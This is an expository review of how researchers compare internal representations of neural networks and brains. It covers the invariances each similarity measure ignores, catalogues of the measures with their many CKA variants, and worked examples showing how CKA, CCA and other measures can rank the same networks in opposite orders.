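# Measures of similarity between neural representations: why there are so many, why they disagree, and how to test them

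## What it means to compare two neural representations

A neural network, whether a computer program or a piece of brain tissue, responds to an input with a pattern of activity across many units. That pattern is the network's representation of the input. Researchers often want to know how similar two networks are internally. To find out, they use a similarity measure, a rule that takes the activity of both networks over the same inputs and returns one score. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) surveys the uses of these scores in cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, from comparing word meanings across languages to validating one system as a model of another.

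Researchers usually draw comparative conclusions from these measures, for example that model A represents images more like a brain than model C does. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained a family of vision models called DINOv3 from scratch, varying the models' size, the amount of training and the kind of picture. They compared each model with brain recordings from people who had looked at the same photographs, and concluded that the largest models, trained on the most photographs of everyday human surroundings, are the most brain-like. For size, the score rises from 0.096 for the smallest model (21 million parameters) to 0.107 for one with 1.1 billion. That ordering is statistically significant, and two other scores show a noisier version of it, but both derive from the same linear fit between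 model and brain. An unrelated measure could well order the models differently, because the gap is only 0.011.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) claim that networks with different training data, goals and kinds of input are converging on one shared way of representing the world. Among the 78 vision models they compared, the more capable ones had more similar representations. Better language models also matched vision models more closely in which items they represented as similar. But the match between language and vision reached only 0.16 on a scale that ends at 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that reflects a strong match obscured by noise or a weak match. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that the trend between language and vision models weakens as the pool of images grows.

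Similarity scores also serve as evidence of ownership. If someone copies a company's language model, retrains it a little and sells it, its internal activity may still reveal the copying. *REEF* (2024) proposes a test for this that uses centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, and reports an average of 0.96 between a model and its derivatives against 0.24 between unrelated models. But Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, compared seven language models, none of them descended from another, and every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80, even after a correction for a known bias in CKA. The REEF test counts models as unrelated only below 0.5. When they ran that test with the same correction, Qwen3-1.7b scored higher with Qwen2.5-7b, from which it does not descend (0.685), than with its own instruction-tuned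 version (0.674).

### Why one cannot simply subtract

Fix a list of *n* inputs and record how strongly each of the *p* units in one layer, or one brain region, responds to each input. The record is a matrix *X* with *n* rows, one per input, and *p* columns, one per unit, and this whole matrix is what researchers usually mean by a representation. Suppose a layer with two units sees three pictures:

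| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 |
| Dog | 3 | 1 |
| Truck | 1 | 4 |

A second network yields its own matrix *Y* for the same pictures. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, explain why subtracting one matrix from the other is a poor way to compare the networks. The rows of the two matrices correspond, because both networks saw the same pictures, but nothing matches the columns. For example, swapping the two columns of the table above changes the order in which the units are listed but leaves the network the same. Yet the distance between the old matrix and the new one (the square root of the summed squared differences) is about 5.1, more than the distance between any two of the pictures in the table.

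Networks can differ in more serious ways than the order of their units. The second network may have a different number of units, and then subtracting one representation from the other has no meaning. A brain scan has voxels instead of units, which are small cubes of tissue that each pool the activity of many neurons. Even when the numbers match, one network may carry in a single unit a distinction that another spreads over fifty, so the axes do not line up. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) shows this with two small networks that learned the same toy task from different random starts. The most active neurons in the two networks look unrelated, but suitable weighted combinations of neurons match almost exactly.

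### Changes that a measure can ignore

The solution is to decide in advance which differences to ignore. A measure is invariant to a change if making that change to either representation never alters the score. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists the main groups of changes, and the cat, the dog and the truck can illustrate each of them. In the original table, the distance is 2 between the cat and the dog, 3 between the cat and the truck, and 3.6 between the dog and the truck.

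- Reordering the units. Swap the columns. All distances and angles between the pictures stay the same.
- Rotation, including mirror images (together, "orthogonal transformations"). Turn the three points by 45 degrees about the origin. Before the turn, only unit 1 separated the dog from the cat. Afterwards both units respond differently to all three pictures, but the distances are still 2, 3 and 3.6. Reordering is a special case of this.
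- Uniform scaling. Double every number, as a recording device with a higher gain might. The distances double, while their ratios and all the angles stay put.
- Shifting. Add 10 to every response of unit 1, as if it had a higher resting level. The distances do not change, but the angle between cat and truck, seen from the origin, falls from about 31 degrees to 15.
- Any invertible linear map, meaning any mixture of stretching, shearing and rotating that another linear map can undo. Multiply unit 1 by ten. The cat is now 20 from the dog and still 3 from the truck, so its nearest neighbour has changed. A map of this kind together with a shift is an affine map.

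Researchers disagree about how far down this list a measure should go. Raghu and colleagues wanted a measure to ignore affine maps because the next layer can cancel them. If unit 1 responds ten times as strongly and the next layer gives it a tenth of the weight, the output is identical. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, accept this but argue that a measure should ignore only rotation and uniform scaling. Training is sensitive to unequal stretching, since gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the data vary most. Networks from different random starts also tend to share their large directions of variation, so the size of a direction carries information that an affine-invariant measure discards. They also prove that affine invariance makes a measure useless once a layer has as many units as there are inputs.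 Even rotation can be too much to ignore. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word representations whose axes have a meaning, such as a scale from dark to bright.

### Six measures

In the formulas below, the rows of *X* and *Y* correspond to the same *n* inputs, each column has mean zero, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience:

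$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\mathrm{corr}\big(d(X),\,d(Y)\big)$$

Here $d(X)$ lists the distances between all $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of inputs in *X*, and the score is the correlation between the two lists, usually a rank correlation. Because RSA compares only distances, it doesn't require matching the units of one representation to those of the other.

Linear CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for this purpose, works on a similar idea:

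$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\;\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

The numerator equals the dot product of two inputs in *X* times their dot product in *Y*, summed over all pairs of inputs. The score is therefore a normalised overlap between two tables of input-by-input similarities, one for *X* and one for *Y*.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for directions that match:

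$$\mathrm{CCA}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i,\qquad \rho_i=\max_{w_i,\,v_i}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xw_i,\;Yv_i)$$

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the two weighted combinations of units, one from each network, that correlate best with each other. It then finds the next best pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on, and averages the *p* correlations $\rho_i$, where *p* is the number of units in the smaller network. Two variants are meant to give less weight to unimportant directions. SVCCA, from Raghu and colleagues, discards the low-variance directions of each representation before running CCA, usually keeping enough to explain 99 per cent of the variance. PWCCA takes a weighted average of the correlations, $\sum_i\alpha_i\rho_i/\sum_i\alpha_i$, where $\alpha_i$ is larger the more closely the *i*-th direction follows the original activity in *X*.

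The Procrustes distance takes the subtraction that failed above and repairs it:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q}\|X-YQ\|_F$$

The Procrustes distance is the difference that remains between two representations after the best rotation or reflection *Q* of one onto the other. If their widths differ, columns of zeros pad the narrower matrix. A smaller distance means the representations are more alike. Williams and colleagues show that it is a metric in the strict sense: it is symmetric, it is zero exactly when a rotation or reflection turns one representation into the other, and it obeys the triangle inequality, so two representations that are both close to a third cannot be far from each other.

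Linear predictivity is the usual choice for comparing models with brains:

$$R^2(Y\to X)=1-\frac{\min_{B}\|X-YB\|_F^2}{\|X\|_F^2}$$

The linear regression score is the share of the variance in *X* that the best linear regression from *Y* explains. Predicting the brain from the model gives a different score from predicting the model from the brain. In practice, researchers adapt this method. For example, Raugel and colleagues penalise large regression weights and report the correlation between predicted and actual responses to images not used in the fit.

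The measure behind the convergence claim of Huh and colleagues is mutual nearest neighbours:

$$\mathrm{MNN}_k(X,Y)=\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i}\big|A_i\cap B_i\big|$$

Mutual *k*-nearest-neighbour similarity finds the *k* inputs closest to each input *i*, which form the set $A_i$ in *X* and the set $B_i$ in *Y*, and measures the share that appear in both sets. A score of 1 means that every input has the same neighbours in both representations, and 0 means that no input shares any. *Back into Plato's Cave* points out that the score approaches 1 trivially as *k* nears the size of the whole set, because both sets of neighbours then include almost every input. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) adds that the measure compares which inputs are neighbours but not how far away they are.

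If one gives these measures the table of three pictures and a rotated copy of it, all six report a perfect match (taking ordinary Euclidean distances throughout). The copy with unit 1 multiplied by ten splits them:

| Measure | Perfect match | Stretched copy |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, rank correlation | 1 | 0.50 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.60 |
| CCA | 1 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance | 0 | 14.4 |
| Linear predictivity | 1 | 1 |
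| Mutual nearest neighbours, *k* = 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

Three inputs are too few for a real comparison, and with so few, CCA and regression would give a score of 1 to almost any pair of two-unit networks. But both would still give this stretched copy a score of 1 with a million pictures. All six scores are correct under their own measures' rules about what counts as a difference.

### Inner activity and outputs

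Comparing the networks' outputs does not necessarily settle such disagreements. Researchers distinguish representational similarity, which concerns inner activity, from functional similarity, which concerns outputs, such as whether two classifiers assign the same labels to the same pictures. In general, neither kind of similarity guarantees the other.

Networks can produce the same outputs from different hidden activity because one layer can undo a change made in the layer before it. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work this out in full for a network with two linear layers, whose output for an input *x* is $W_2W_1x$. Replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$, for any invertible *Q*, changes the hidden activity but not the output. They also adjusted the weights of a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits until its hidden activity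 for 1,024 training images, plotted as a picture, showed two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class as before.

Conversely, two networks can have the same hidden activity but different outputs. In the table of three pictures, the network detects dogs if the next layer reads only unit 1, and trucks if it reads only unit 2.

Braun and colleagues also let the weights of such linear networks drift randomly among equally good solutions and measured how similar the hidden layers were. How well one layer linearly predicted another depended mainly on which type of solution each network had, and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function. RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably whenever the geometry of either network's hidden layer was unconstrained. However, among the solutions most robust to noise in the weights, the task and the data fix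 the geometry of the hidden layer up to rotation, and the digit network had an orderly, task-shaped geometry before it was used to draw elephants. So the proof establishes that function and representation can vary independently, but how often they do in networks produced by ordinary training is an empirical question.

Two partial implications also hold. Klabunde and colleagues observe that if two networks behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification step accounts for the whole difference. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) use a stricter definition, under which two representations are similar when they contain exactly the same information about the input. They prove that similarity in this sense guarantees functional similarity on every task whose answer depends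 only on the input. The reverse still fails, because two networks can solve a task equally well and discard different irrelevant details. The dog and truck detectors are consistent with the theorem because "functional" here refers to what an ideal readout could extract, and an ideal readout could get either answer from either network. The theorem requires exact equality of information, which a CKA of 0.8 does not establish.

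Behaviour is therefore relevant evidence about a measure, but it can't settle whether the measure is right. The formulas can't settle this either. CCA ignores a stretch and RSA does not, but whether the stretch should matter depends on the purpose of the comparison. About a hundred measures are in use, counting variants, so a researcher can often find one that ranks model A closer to the brain than model C and another that ranks them the other way round. Choosing between two such measures on evidence requires cases where something other than the measures determines which representations should count as similar. This leaves open what could supply such cases, and how far the results would apply to the brains and models that people actually want to compare.

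## Catalogues of the measures, and why the count runs from thirty to a hundred

A catalogue of computer code lists about a hundred measures, while a survey of published definitions lists 36. The two catalogues cover much the same methods but differ in what they count as a separate measure. A third catalogue describes whole studies and treats the measure as one of five choices a researcher makes.

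### Thirty-six definitions in six families

The survey by Klabunde and colleagues, which appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2025, formally defines 53 measures. Seventeen of them concern functional similarity. The survey sorts the other 36, which are representational, by what they do with the two representations:

| Family | Measures | What the measure compares |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical correlation | 4 | The directions that correlate best (CCA, SVCCA, PWCCA) |
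| Alignment | 9 | The representations themselves, after fitting one to the other (Procrustes distance, linear predictivity) |
| Similarity matrices | 9 | Tables of input-by-input similarities (RSA, CKA) |
| Neighbours | 4 | The inputs closest to each input |
| Topology | 3 | How the inputs join up into clusters or loops |
| Descriptive statistics | 7 | One summary number per representation |

Mutual nearest neighbours belongs to the neighbours family, but the survey lists a close relative instead, *k*-NN Jaccard similarity. Mutual nearest neighbours divides the number of shared neighbours by *k*, while Jaccard divides it by the number of inputs that are neighbours in at least one of the two representations. The two measures can rank pairs of networks differently. Suppose that in one pair, every input shares 5 of its 10 neighbours. Mutual nearest neighbours gives 5/10, or 0.50, and Jaccard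 gives 5/15, or 0.33. In a second pair, half of the inputs share 9 of their 10 neighbours and the other half share none. This pair scores 0.45 on mutual nearest neighbours and 0.41 on Jaccard, so it is less alike than the first pair according to mutual nearest neighbours but more alike according to Jaccard. Whether to count these as one measure or two in a catalogue is a matter of taste.

Representation topology divergence (RTD) belongs to the topology family. It puts the distances within each representation on a common scale, then builds a graph for each by linking any two inputs closer than some threshold. It also builds a combined graph, which links two inputs if they are close in either representation. If the combined graph has fewer separate clusters than the graph of one representation alone, the two representations group the inputs differently at that threshold. RTD raises the threshold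 step by step and adds up the ranges over which such differences last. In the table of three pictures, the cat joins the dog first, but in the copy with unit 1 multiplied by ten it joins the truck first, so the divergence between the two is above zero.

Descriptive statistics differ from the other families because each one describes a single representation. "Magnitude" is the length of the average row, which is 2.6 for the three pictures. A researcher compares two networks by subtracting one magnitude from the other. But the magnitude is still 2.6 if the cat and the truck exchange rows, so the difference is zero between two networks that are identical except that their responses to cats and trucks are swapped. Excluding these seven statistics, on the ground that they are not really comparisons, reduces the survey's count to 29.

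### Twelve computations called CKA

Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, collected the similarity measures in 14 code packages that researchers use. They converted the inputs to a common format and gave each function a name that reflects its mathematics. If two functions with the same name returned different scores, they made the names more specific. The resulting register contains about 100 measures.

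Most of the gap between 36 and 100 comes from looking more closely at the same things. CKA, for instance, has one row in the survey. In five packages, Cloos and colleagues needed 12 names to tell its versions apart. All of them follow one general formula:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{h(K,L)}{\sqrt{h(K,K)}\;\sqrt{h(L,L)}}$$

Here *K* and *L* are the tables of input-by-input similarities for the two networks, and *h* is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures the statistical dependence between them. The formula leaves three choices open. The pair from the previous section, the three pictures and the copy with unit 1 multiplied by ten, shows how each choice can affect the score. Linear CKA gave that pair 0.60.

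1. **The kernel**, which is the rule for filling in the tables. The linear kernel takes the dot product of two inputs. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel uses $\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, which falls from 1 towards 0 as two inputs move apart, at a rate that the researcher sets through $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ equals the median distance within each representation, the pair scores 0.61. If $\sigma$ is 1 for both, it scores 0.996, because at that setting nearly every picture counts as similar only to itself, in both representations.
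2. **The estimator of HSIC**. The usual one is $\mathrm{Tr}(KCLC)/(n-1)^2$, where *C* is a matrix that subtracts the means. The sum includes the diagonals of the tables, that is, the similarity of each input to itself. Another estimator centres the tables in the same way but then uses only the entries below the diagonal, and with it the linear score drops from 0.60 to 0.43 (the constant in front of the estimator cancels out of the ratio). A third sets the diagonals to zero at the start and adds correction terms to remove the bias, and it needs at least four inputs.
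3. **The final score**. Some packages report the ratio itself. Others report its arccosine, which turns CKA into a metric. For this pair that is 0.93 radians, and a high value now means that the representations differ.

Two kernels, three estimators and two ways of scoring already allow twelve combinations, so reporting "a CKA of 0.6" does not fully specify the computation.

Cloos and colleagues then measured how much implementations that share a vague name disagree. They judged each naming scheme by its naming complexity, which should be low, and its consistency error, which should be zero. Naming complexity is the number of distinct names divided by the number of implementations. With 20 implementations, calling them all "CKA" gives a complexity of 1/20, and giving each its own name gives 1. Consistency error is the average squared difference between the scores that implementations with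 the same name assign to the same data.

They generated the data by drawing a random matrix of 40 inputs by 20 units, with much more variance in some directions than in others, and adding noise to it to make a second matrix. They did this at ten noise levels, from none to a standard deviation of 10, for each of ten random matrices, which gave 100 pairs. Only their own naming scheme and the trivial one, which gives every implementation a separate name, had zero error. Dropping any one of the kernel, the estimator or the scoring method from the names made the error nonzero again.

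The zero was expected, since Cloos and colleagues had refined their names until the scores agreed, but it is informative that all three specifications turned out to be necessary. The size of the disagreement is harder to generalise. The choice of estimator matters more with only 40 inputs than it would with thousands, because the bias of the usual estimator shrinks in proportion to the number of inputs. Squared error also counts a CKA score and its arccosine as disagreeing, although the arccosine is a function of the score and always puts pairs in the same order of similarity. A researcher who only wants to rank models can treat those two as one measure. The other choices cannot be merged in this way, because no simple rescaling turned one variant of CKA into another when Cloos and colleagues plotted them against each other across datasets.

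A package that offers only one variant of a measure can sometimes be used to compute another. For example, a package with only linear CKA can produce the RBF version if the user computes the RBF table, takes its matrix square root, and feeds that in as if it were a representation. But Cloos and colleagues know of no straightforward way to get the unbiased estimator from a package that has only the biased one. Many packages implement just a few of the variants, and different ones, so a reader may be unable to convert scores from two studies to a common version.

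### The measure as one choice among five

Sucholutsky and colleagues found that most studies in the fields they surveyed involve the same five choices: the data, the two systems, the measurements taken from each, an optional transformation of those measurements, and the function that produces the score. In their example, which compares a macaque with a human, the data are pictures and the systems are the two brains. The measurements are electrode recordings from the monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a region that handles object vision, and scans of the same region in the human. The transformation and the function are the two steps of RSA, which converts each set of measurements into a table of distances and then compares the tables.

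This scheme divides the measures differently again, treating RSA as a transformation followed by any of several functions. Four of the nine functions that Sucholutsky and colleagues list as examples compare the tables of distances that this transformation produces: Pearson correlation, rank correlation, cosine similarity, and a cosine similarity corrected for noise. The survey also describes RSA as a framework in which the inner and outer similarity functions can vary, but counts it as one measure.

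Sucholutsky and colleagues also say that specifying CKA unambiguously takes slightly more detail than the twelve names give. A paper should state the estimator as well as the kernel, and whether the reported number is CKA, its arccosine, or 1 minus CKA. It should also state whether the calculation uses all pairs of inputs or only near neighbours, as in a local version of CKA that Huh and colleagues used. These recommendations are not independent support for the register of code, because Cloos and Cueva co-authored both papers.

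Even a complete specification of the measure leaves out the first of the five choices, the condition set, meaning the inputs or groups of inputs that form the rows of the similarity table. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) reviews a series of proposed improvements to measures that compare these tables, and observes that all of them concern how to use a finished table. Studies that name their measures precisely could still report incomparable scores if they use different condition sets.

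### Why measures multiply

Some of the variety is justified, because two measures can give different results that are both useful, and no single score could give both. Sucholutsky and colleagues imagine one system in which 99 per cent of neurons encode signal A and 1 per cent encode signal B, and another with the proportions reversed. Linear regression scores the two as identical, because each can be fully predicted from the other. RSA scores them as very different, because most of their activity encodes different signals.

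Much of the rest comes from researchers in different fields not reading each other's work. Sucholutsky and colleagues compare the literature to the Tower of Babel because the same ideas reappear under new names. For example, the survey includes *k*-NN Jaccard similarity, which other researchers had already called "nearest neighbor graph similarity" and "nearest neighbor topological similarity". It also includes linear CKA, which is the same as the RV coefficient, a statistic for comparing data matrices. The neuroscientist Alex Williams writes in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* that RSA and CKA are also equivalent once RSA includes a centring step. He criticises the habit of producing metrics that are "technically novel but only marginally different" from existing ones. He does not oppose all new measures, and has co-authored at least three of the survey's 36.

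Researchers have also often proposed a measure together with a new criterion of quality and ignored the earlier criteria, as Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) object in *ReSi*, a benchmark of 24 measures. The survey's review of past tests supports this. The paper that introduced PWCCA argued that a measure should recognise that two representations share some units even if the rest are random noise, and PWCCA did this best. The paper that introduced RTD generated points in a growing number of clusters arranged in a ring, and tested whether the measured difference from a single cluster grew with the number of clusters. RTD ranked them in exactly the right order, while CKA and SVCCA did poorly. In the paper that proposed the Riemannian distance, another measure from the similarity-matrix family, it was the best at recognising a brain recording from a small sample of its units. ContraSim,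 which uses a trained neural network to compare representations, beat CKA at matching images to captions after training for that task.

One exception is the paper that proposed normalised Bures similarity, a relative of the Procrustes distance. It tested the measure against CKA on whether networks trained on similar datasets look more alike, and the result was inconclusive. The criteria are also reasonable, since someone who cares about clusters should want a measure that can count them. But a measure's success on a test its inventors chose is weak evidence that it will do well on anything else.

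Data preparation is a less obvious source of variants. Before applying the formula, a researcher may subtract each unit's mean, scale the whole matrix to a standard size, or scale each input separately. Klabunde and colleagues point out that such steps change which differences affect a measure. Centring, for example, makes any measure insensitive to shifts. They also found that the Procrustes distance's performance in past tests depended strongly on the normalisation. The ReSi benchmark accordingly lists separate Procrustes measures for data that are centred and rescaled and data that are only centred.

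Image networks require a further decision, because a layer often responds at many positions in each picture. Suppose a layer has 512 channels at each of 49 positions and is given 1,000 pictures. Treating each picture as a row gives a matrix of 1,000 by 25,088, while treating each position in each picture as a row gives one of 49,000 by 512. A measure that ignores the order of the columns ignores only the order of the channels in the second matrix, but in the first it also ignores where in the picture a response occurred. In language models such as BERT, a few units often have far larger means and variances than the others and dominate any cosine similarity. The survey cites work in which standardising every unit brought the model's similarities between words closer to human judgements, but it also warns that normalising without such a reason can do harm. Papers do not always report these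 decisions, and Cloos and colleagues note that the differences between methods may be visible only in a detailed reading of the code.

Finally, more people are working on the subject. ICLR's *Representational Alignment (Re$^4$-Align)* (2026), the description of a workshop at a large machine learning conference, counts 688 related submissions to the 2026 conference, against 443 in 2025 and 303 in 2024, an average rise of 51 per cent a year. It does not say how fast the conference as a whole grew. The count covers the whole topic, so most of these papers probably use measures without proposing any, but even a small share of them could add many new measures.

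### Many measures, few comparisons

Testing has not kept up with the number of measures. Klabunde and colleagues collected the comparative tests of representational measures in one table, where each column gives one test's ranking of the measures it compared. Seven of the 22 columns come from the ReSi benchmark, and the other fifteen come from nine papers, most of which compared only a few measures. One prominent study of whether measures track changes in a model's accuracy covered CKA, PWCCA and the Procrustes distance. The test with rings of clusters covered four measures, and the caption test covered two. About ten of the survey's 36 measures do not appear in the table.

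The table shows no overall winner, and its ranks are rough. Most tests have several versions, with different models or datasets. Klabunde and colleagues ranked the measures within each version, averaged the ranks, and ranked the averages. This hides much of the variation between versions. In one of the ReSi tests, *k*-NN Jaccard similarity came first on average, but its rank in individual versions ranged from 1st to 18th. The ranks also don't show whether the difference between measures with adjacent ranks was large or statistically significant. In one case, a measure came last because it could not be computed for some of the models.

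The columns cover such different sets of measures that their results cannot be combined into a single ranking. Ranking first among two measures is not equivalent to ranking first among 24, and a measure's absence from a test is not evidence for or against it. Researchers have begun to compare new measures with more of the existing ones. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) adds another group of measures, based on how a random walk would spread from input to input, and tests them on two public benchmarks using the benchmarks' own models and evaluation rules. On one of these, ReSi, it compares them with 24 existing measures.

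## Mathematical analysis: what each measure ignores

Some of the disagreement between measures would remain even with perfect recordings and unlimited data, because their formulas give different weights to the same differences. Even in a small example, two measures can rank the same representations in opposite orders.

### One comparison, opposite answers

Take 32 pictures that cover every combination of five two-way properties: animal or vehicle, large or small, facing left or right, by day or by night, photograph or drawing. Three networks see them. Each network has three units, and each unit tracks one property, with a positive response to half of the pictures and an equal negative response to the other half. Call the length of a unit's column in the matrix its strength:

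| Property | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or vehicle | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Large or small | 1 | 5 | none |
| Left or right | 1 | 5 | none |
| Day or night | none | none | 1 |
| Photograph or drawing | none | none | 1 |

Every combination of properties occurs once, so the five response patterns are uncorrelated and have mean zero. The patterns are orthonormal directions, and their strengths in each matrix are its singular values.

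B has all three of A's directions, but at equal strength. C shares only A's strong direction and has two weak ones that A lacks. Is A more like B or C?

CCA matches all three directions of A with B, so the average correlation is 1. Between A and C, it finds one perfect match and two correlations of zero, so the average is 0.33. Linear CKA squares the strengths, multiplies them direction by direction, adds the products and divides the sum by a normalising term. For A and B, the sum is 100 × 25 + 1 × 25 + 1 × 25 = 2,550, and dividing by 4,331 gives 0.59. For A and C, the result is 10,000 divided by 10,002, or 0.9998.

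The Procrustes distance needs a small conversion to fit on the same scale. If both matrices first have their overall size set to 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2*s*, where

$$s(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^{\top}Y\|_*}{\|X\|_F\,\|Y\|_F}$$

and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values. This *s* is the normalised Procrustes similarity, and it equals 60/87.5 = 0.69 for A and B and 100/102 = 0.98 for A and C.

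| Measure | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, *k* = 3 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Linear predictivity, predicting A | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Normalised Procrustes similarity | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Linear CKA | 0.59 | 0.9998 |

The first three measures put B closer to A, and the last two put C closer. A and C score zero for nearest neighbours despite a CKA of 0.9998 because the strong direction only separates the animals from the vehicles. That leaves 15 other pictures on the same side as any given one. The weak directions determine which of those 15 are nearest, and A and C have no weak direction in common.

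Suppose we are comparing the representations to find out whether a network can tell large objects from small ones. This label lies along A's second direction. A linear readout predicts it perfectly from A and from B, but only at chance from C. For this label, CCA is therefore right to rank B closer to A than C is, and CKA and Procrustes get the order wrong.

But that answer assumes that the units have no noise. If every unit has random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the best possible guess about size is right 57 per cent of the time from A, 81 per cent from B and 50 per cent from C. A is now closer to C than to B, which agrees with CKA. If the standard deviation is only 0.05, the figure for A is back above 99.9 per cent, which agrees with CCA. So even for a given label, which measure is better depends on the amount of noise.

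### Weighting by strength

The example follows a general rule. Suppose every direction in one network either coincides with a direction in the other or is unrelated to all of them, and let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the strengths of direction *i* in the two networks. For networks with equally many directions, the three symmetric measures then have one formula:

$$S_q=\frac{\sum_i (a_i b_i)^q}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^{2q}}\;\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^{2q}}}$$

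Setting *q* = 0 and counting only directions with nonzero strength gives CCA. Setting *q* = 1 gives the normalised Procrustes similarity, and *q* = 2 gives linear CKA. A direction that both networks have at strength *a* adds 1 to the sum in CCA, $a^2$ in Procrustes and $a^4$ in CKA. A direction ten times as strong as another therefore counts the same in CCA, a hundred times as much in Procrustes and ten thousand times as much in CKA.

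In real networks, directions overlap only partly, and Kornblith and colleagues derived the formulas for that case. The average squared canonical correlation sums the squared overlaps between all pairs of directions with equal weight. CKA weights each squared overlap by the product of the two directions' variances. Linear predictivity weights it only by the variance of the direction in the network being predicted and ignores the variance of the direction in the other network. Procrustes can't be written as a sum of this kind, except in the simple case above.

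PWCCA, the variant of CCA meant to favour important directions, is close to linear predictivity, but its weights use absolute values where linear predictivity uses squares. As a result, rotating a representation can change its PWCCA score, as Kornblith and colleagues record in their table of invariances.

Procrustes lies between CCA and CKA, but it can be far from either. Suppose two networks share one direction of strength 10, and each also has a thousand directions of strength 1 that the other lacks. The shared direction holds 9 per cent of the variance. CKA is 0.91, the Procrustes similarity is 0.09 and CCA is 0.001. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, derived how sensitive CKA and Procrustes are to each component's variance and used the result to explain why CKA emphasizes the largest components. Ding, Denain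 and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, saw the effect in experiments, where CKA did not detect the loss of most small components, while PWCCA was too sensitive to a change of random seed.

Strength also depends on how many units carry a signal. If A has a hundred copies of its size unit instead of one, the strength of that direction rises from 1 to 10. Linear CKA between A and this enlarged A is 0.71, although the enlarged network contains no new signal. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that an exact match between two networks' essential features, ignoring scale and duplication, does not determine their linear CKA. This complicates the use of linear CKA on brain recordings, because the number of cells of each kind in the data depends partly on where the electrodes happened to go.

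### Measures that use only the order of distances

Strengths matter less to a measure that uses only the order of the distances between inputs. *From Plato to Aristotle* arranges such measures by how much of the geometry they use. The full set of distances determines their order from smallest to largest. That order determines how the other inputs rank by distance from each input, and this ranking determines each input's nearest neighbours, but the reverse does not hold at any step. If a nonlinear increasing function is applied to all the distances, rank-correlation RSA and nearest-neighbour measures still give a perfect score, while CKA falls.

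Even this ordering of the measures is only partial. Some researchers compare two networks by their minimum spanning trees, which join all the inputs with the least total length of line, and count the lines the trees share. Two networks can have the same tree but different neighbours, or the same neighbours but different trees, so passing one test doesn't guarantee passing the other.

The guarantee also holds only for perfect matches. If every distance matches between two networks, so does every neighbour. But the distances in A and C almost match, as judged by CKA, and the two networks have no nearest neighbours in common. A high CKA therefore does not guarantee a match on everything below it on the ladder.

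### Should a measure ignore every linear map?

The case for CCA was that the next layer can undo any stretching of the representation. Kornblith and colleagues begin their objection with a theorem about layers that have at least as many units as there are inputs.

Let *X* and *Y* be two representations of *n* inputs, with *p* ≥ *n* units each, and suppose that both have rank *n*, as they normally would. The columns of each then span every possible pattern of response to the *n* inputs, so there is an invertible matrix *M* with *XM* = *Y*. A measure that ignores invertible maps must therefore give *X* and *Y* the same score against any third representation *Z*, even if *X* comes from a trained network and *Y* is pure noise.

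With centred data, *n* − 1 units are enough, which is why the earlier stretched example, with two units and three pictures, gave trivially perfect scores. Layers often meet this condition in practice. The image layer in the previous section had 25,088 columns for 1,000 pictures, and CCA gives a perfect score to almost any two layers of that shape.

A defender of CCA can answer that the problem is a shortage of data, which could be fixed by using more pictures or by treating each position as a separate row. Kornblith and colleagues reply that some layers have more units than the training set has examples, and that it is "somewhat unnatural" for a measure to need more data than was used to train the network. SVCCA avoids the problem by dropping weak directions first, but it then ignores an invertible map only if the map leaves the same directions above the cutoff.

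Their deeper objection would apply even with unlimited data. A measure that ignores every linear map scores two networks the same whether they match only in their large directions or only in their small ones. Suppose network D has A's two weak directions and a new strong one. Its mean CCA with A is 0.67, twice C's, but its linear CKA with A is 0.0002. Kornblith and colleagues think CCA ranks C and D the wrong way round, because networks trained from different random starts agree in their large components. Distances dominated by those components are also useful in practice, for example for judging whether two images look alike.

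This evidence is a reason to consider scale when studying what training tends to produce. It is a weaker reason when studying what a finished network can compute, because each layer has already adjusted to whatever scale it receives from the layer before.

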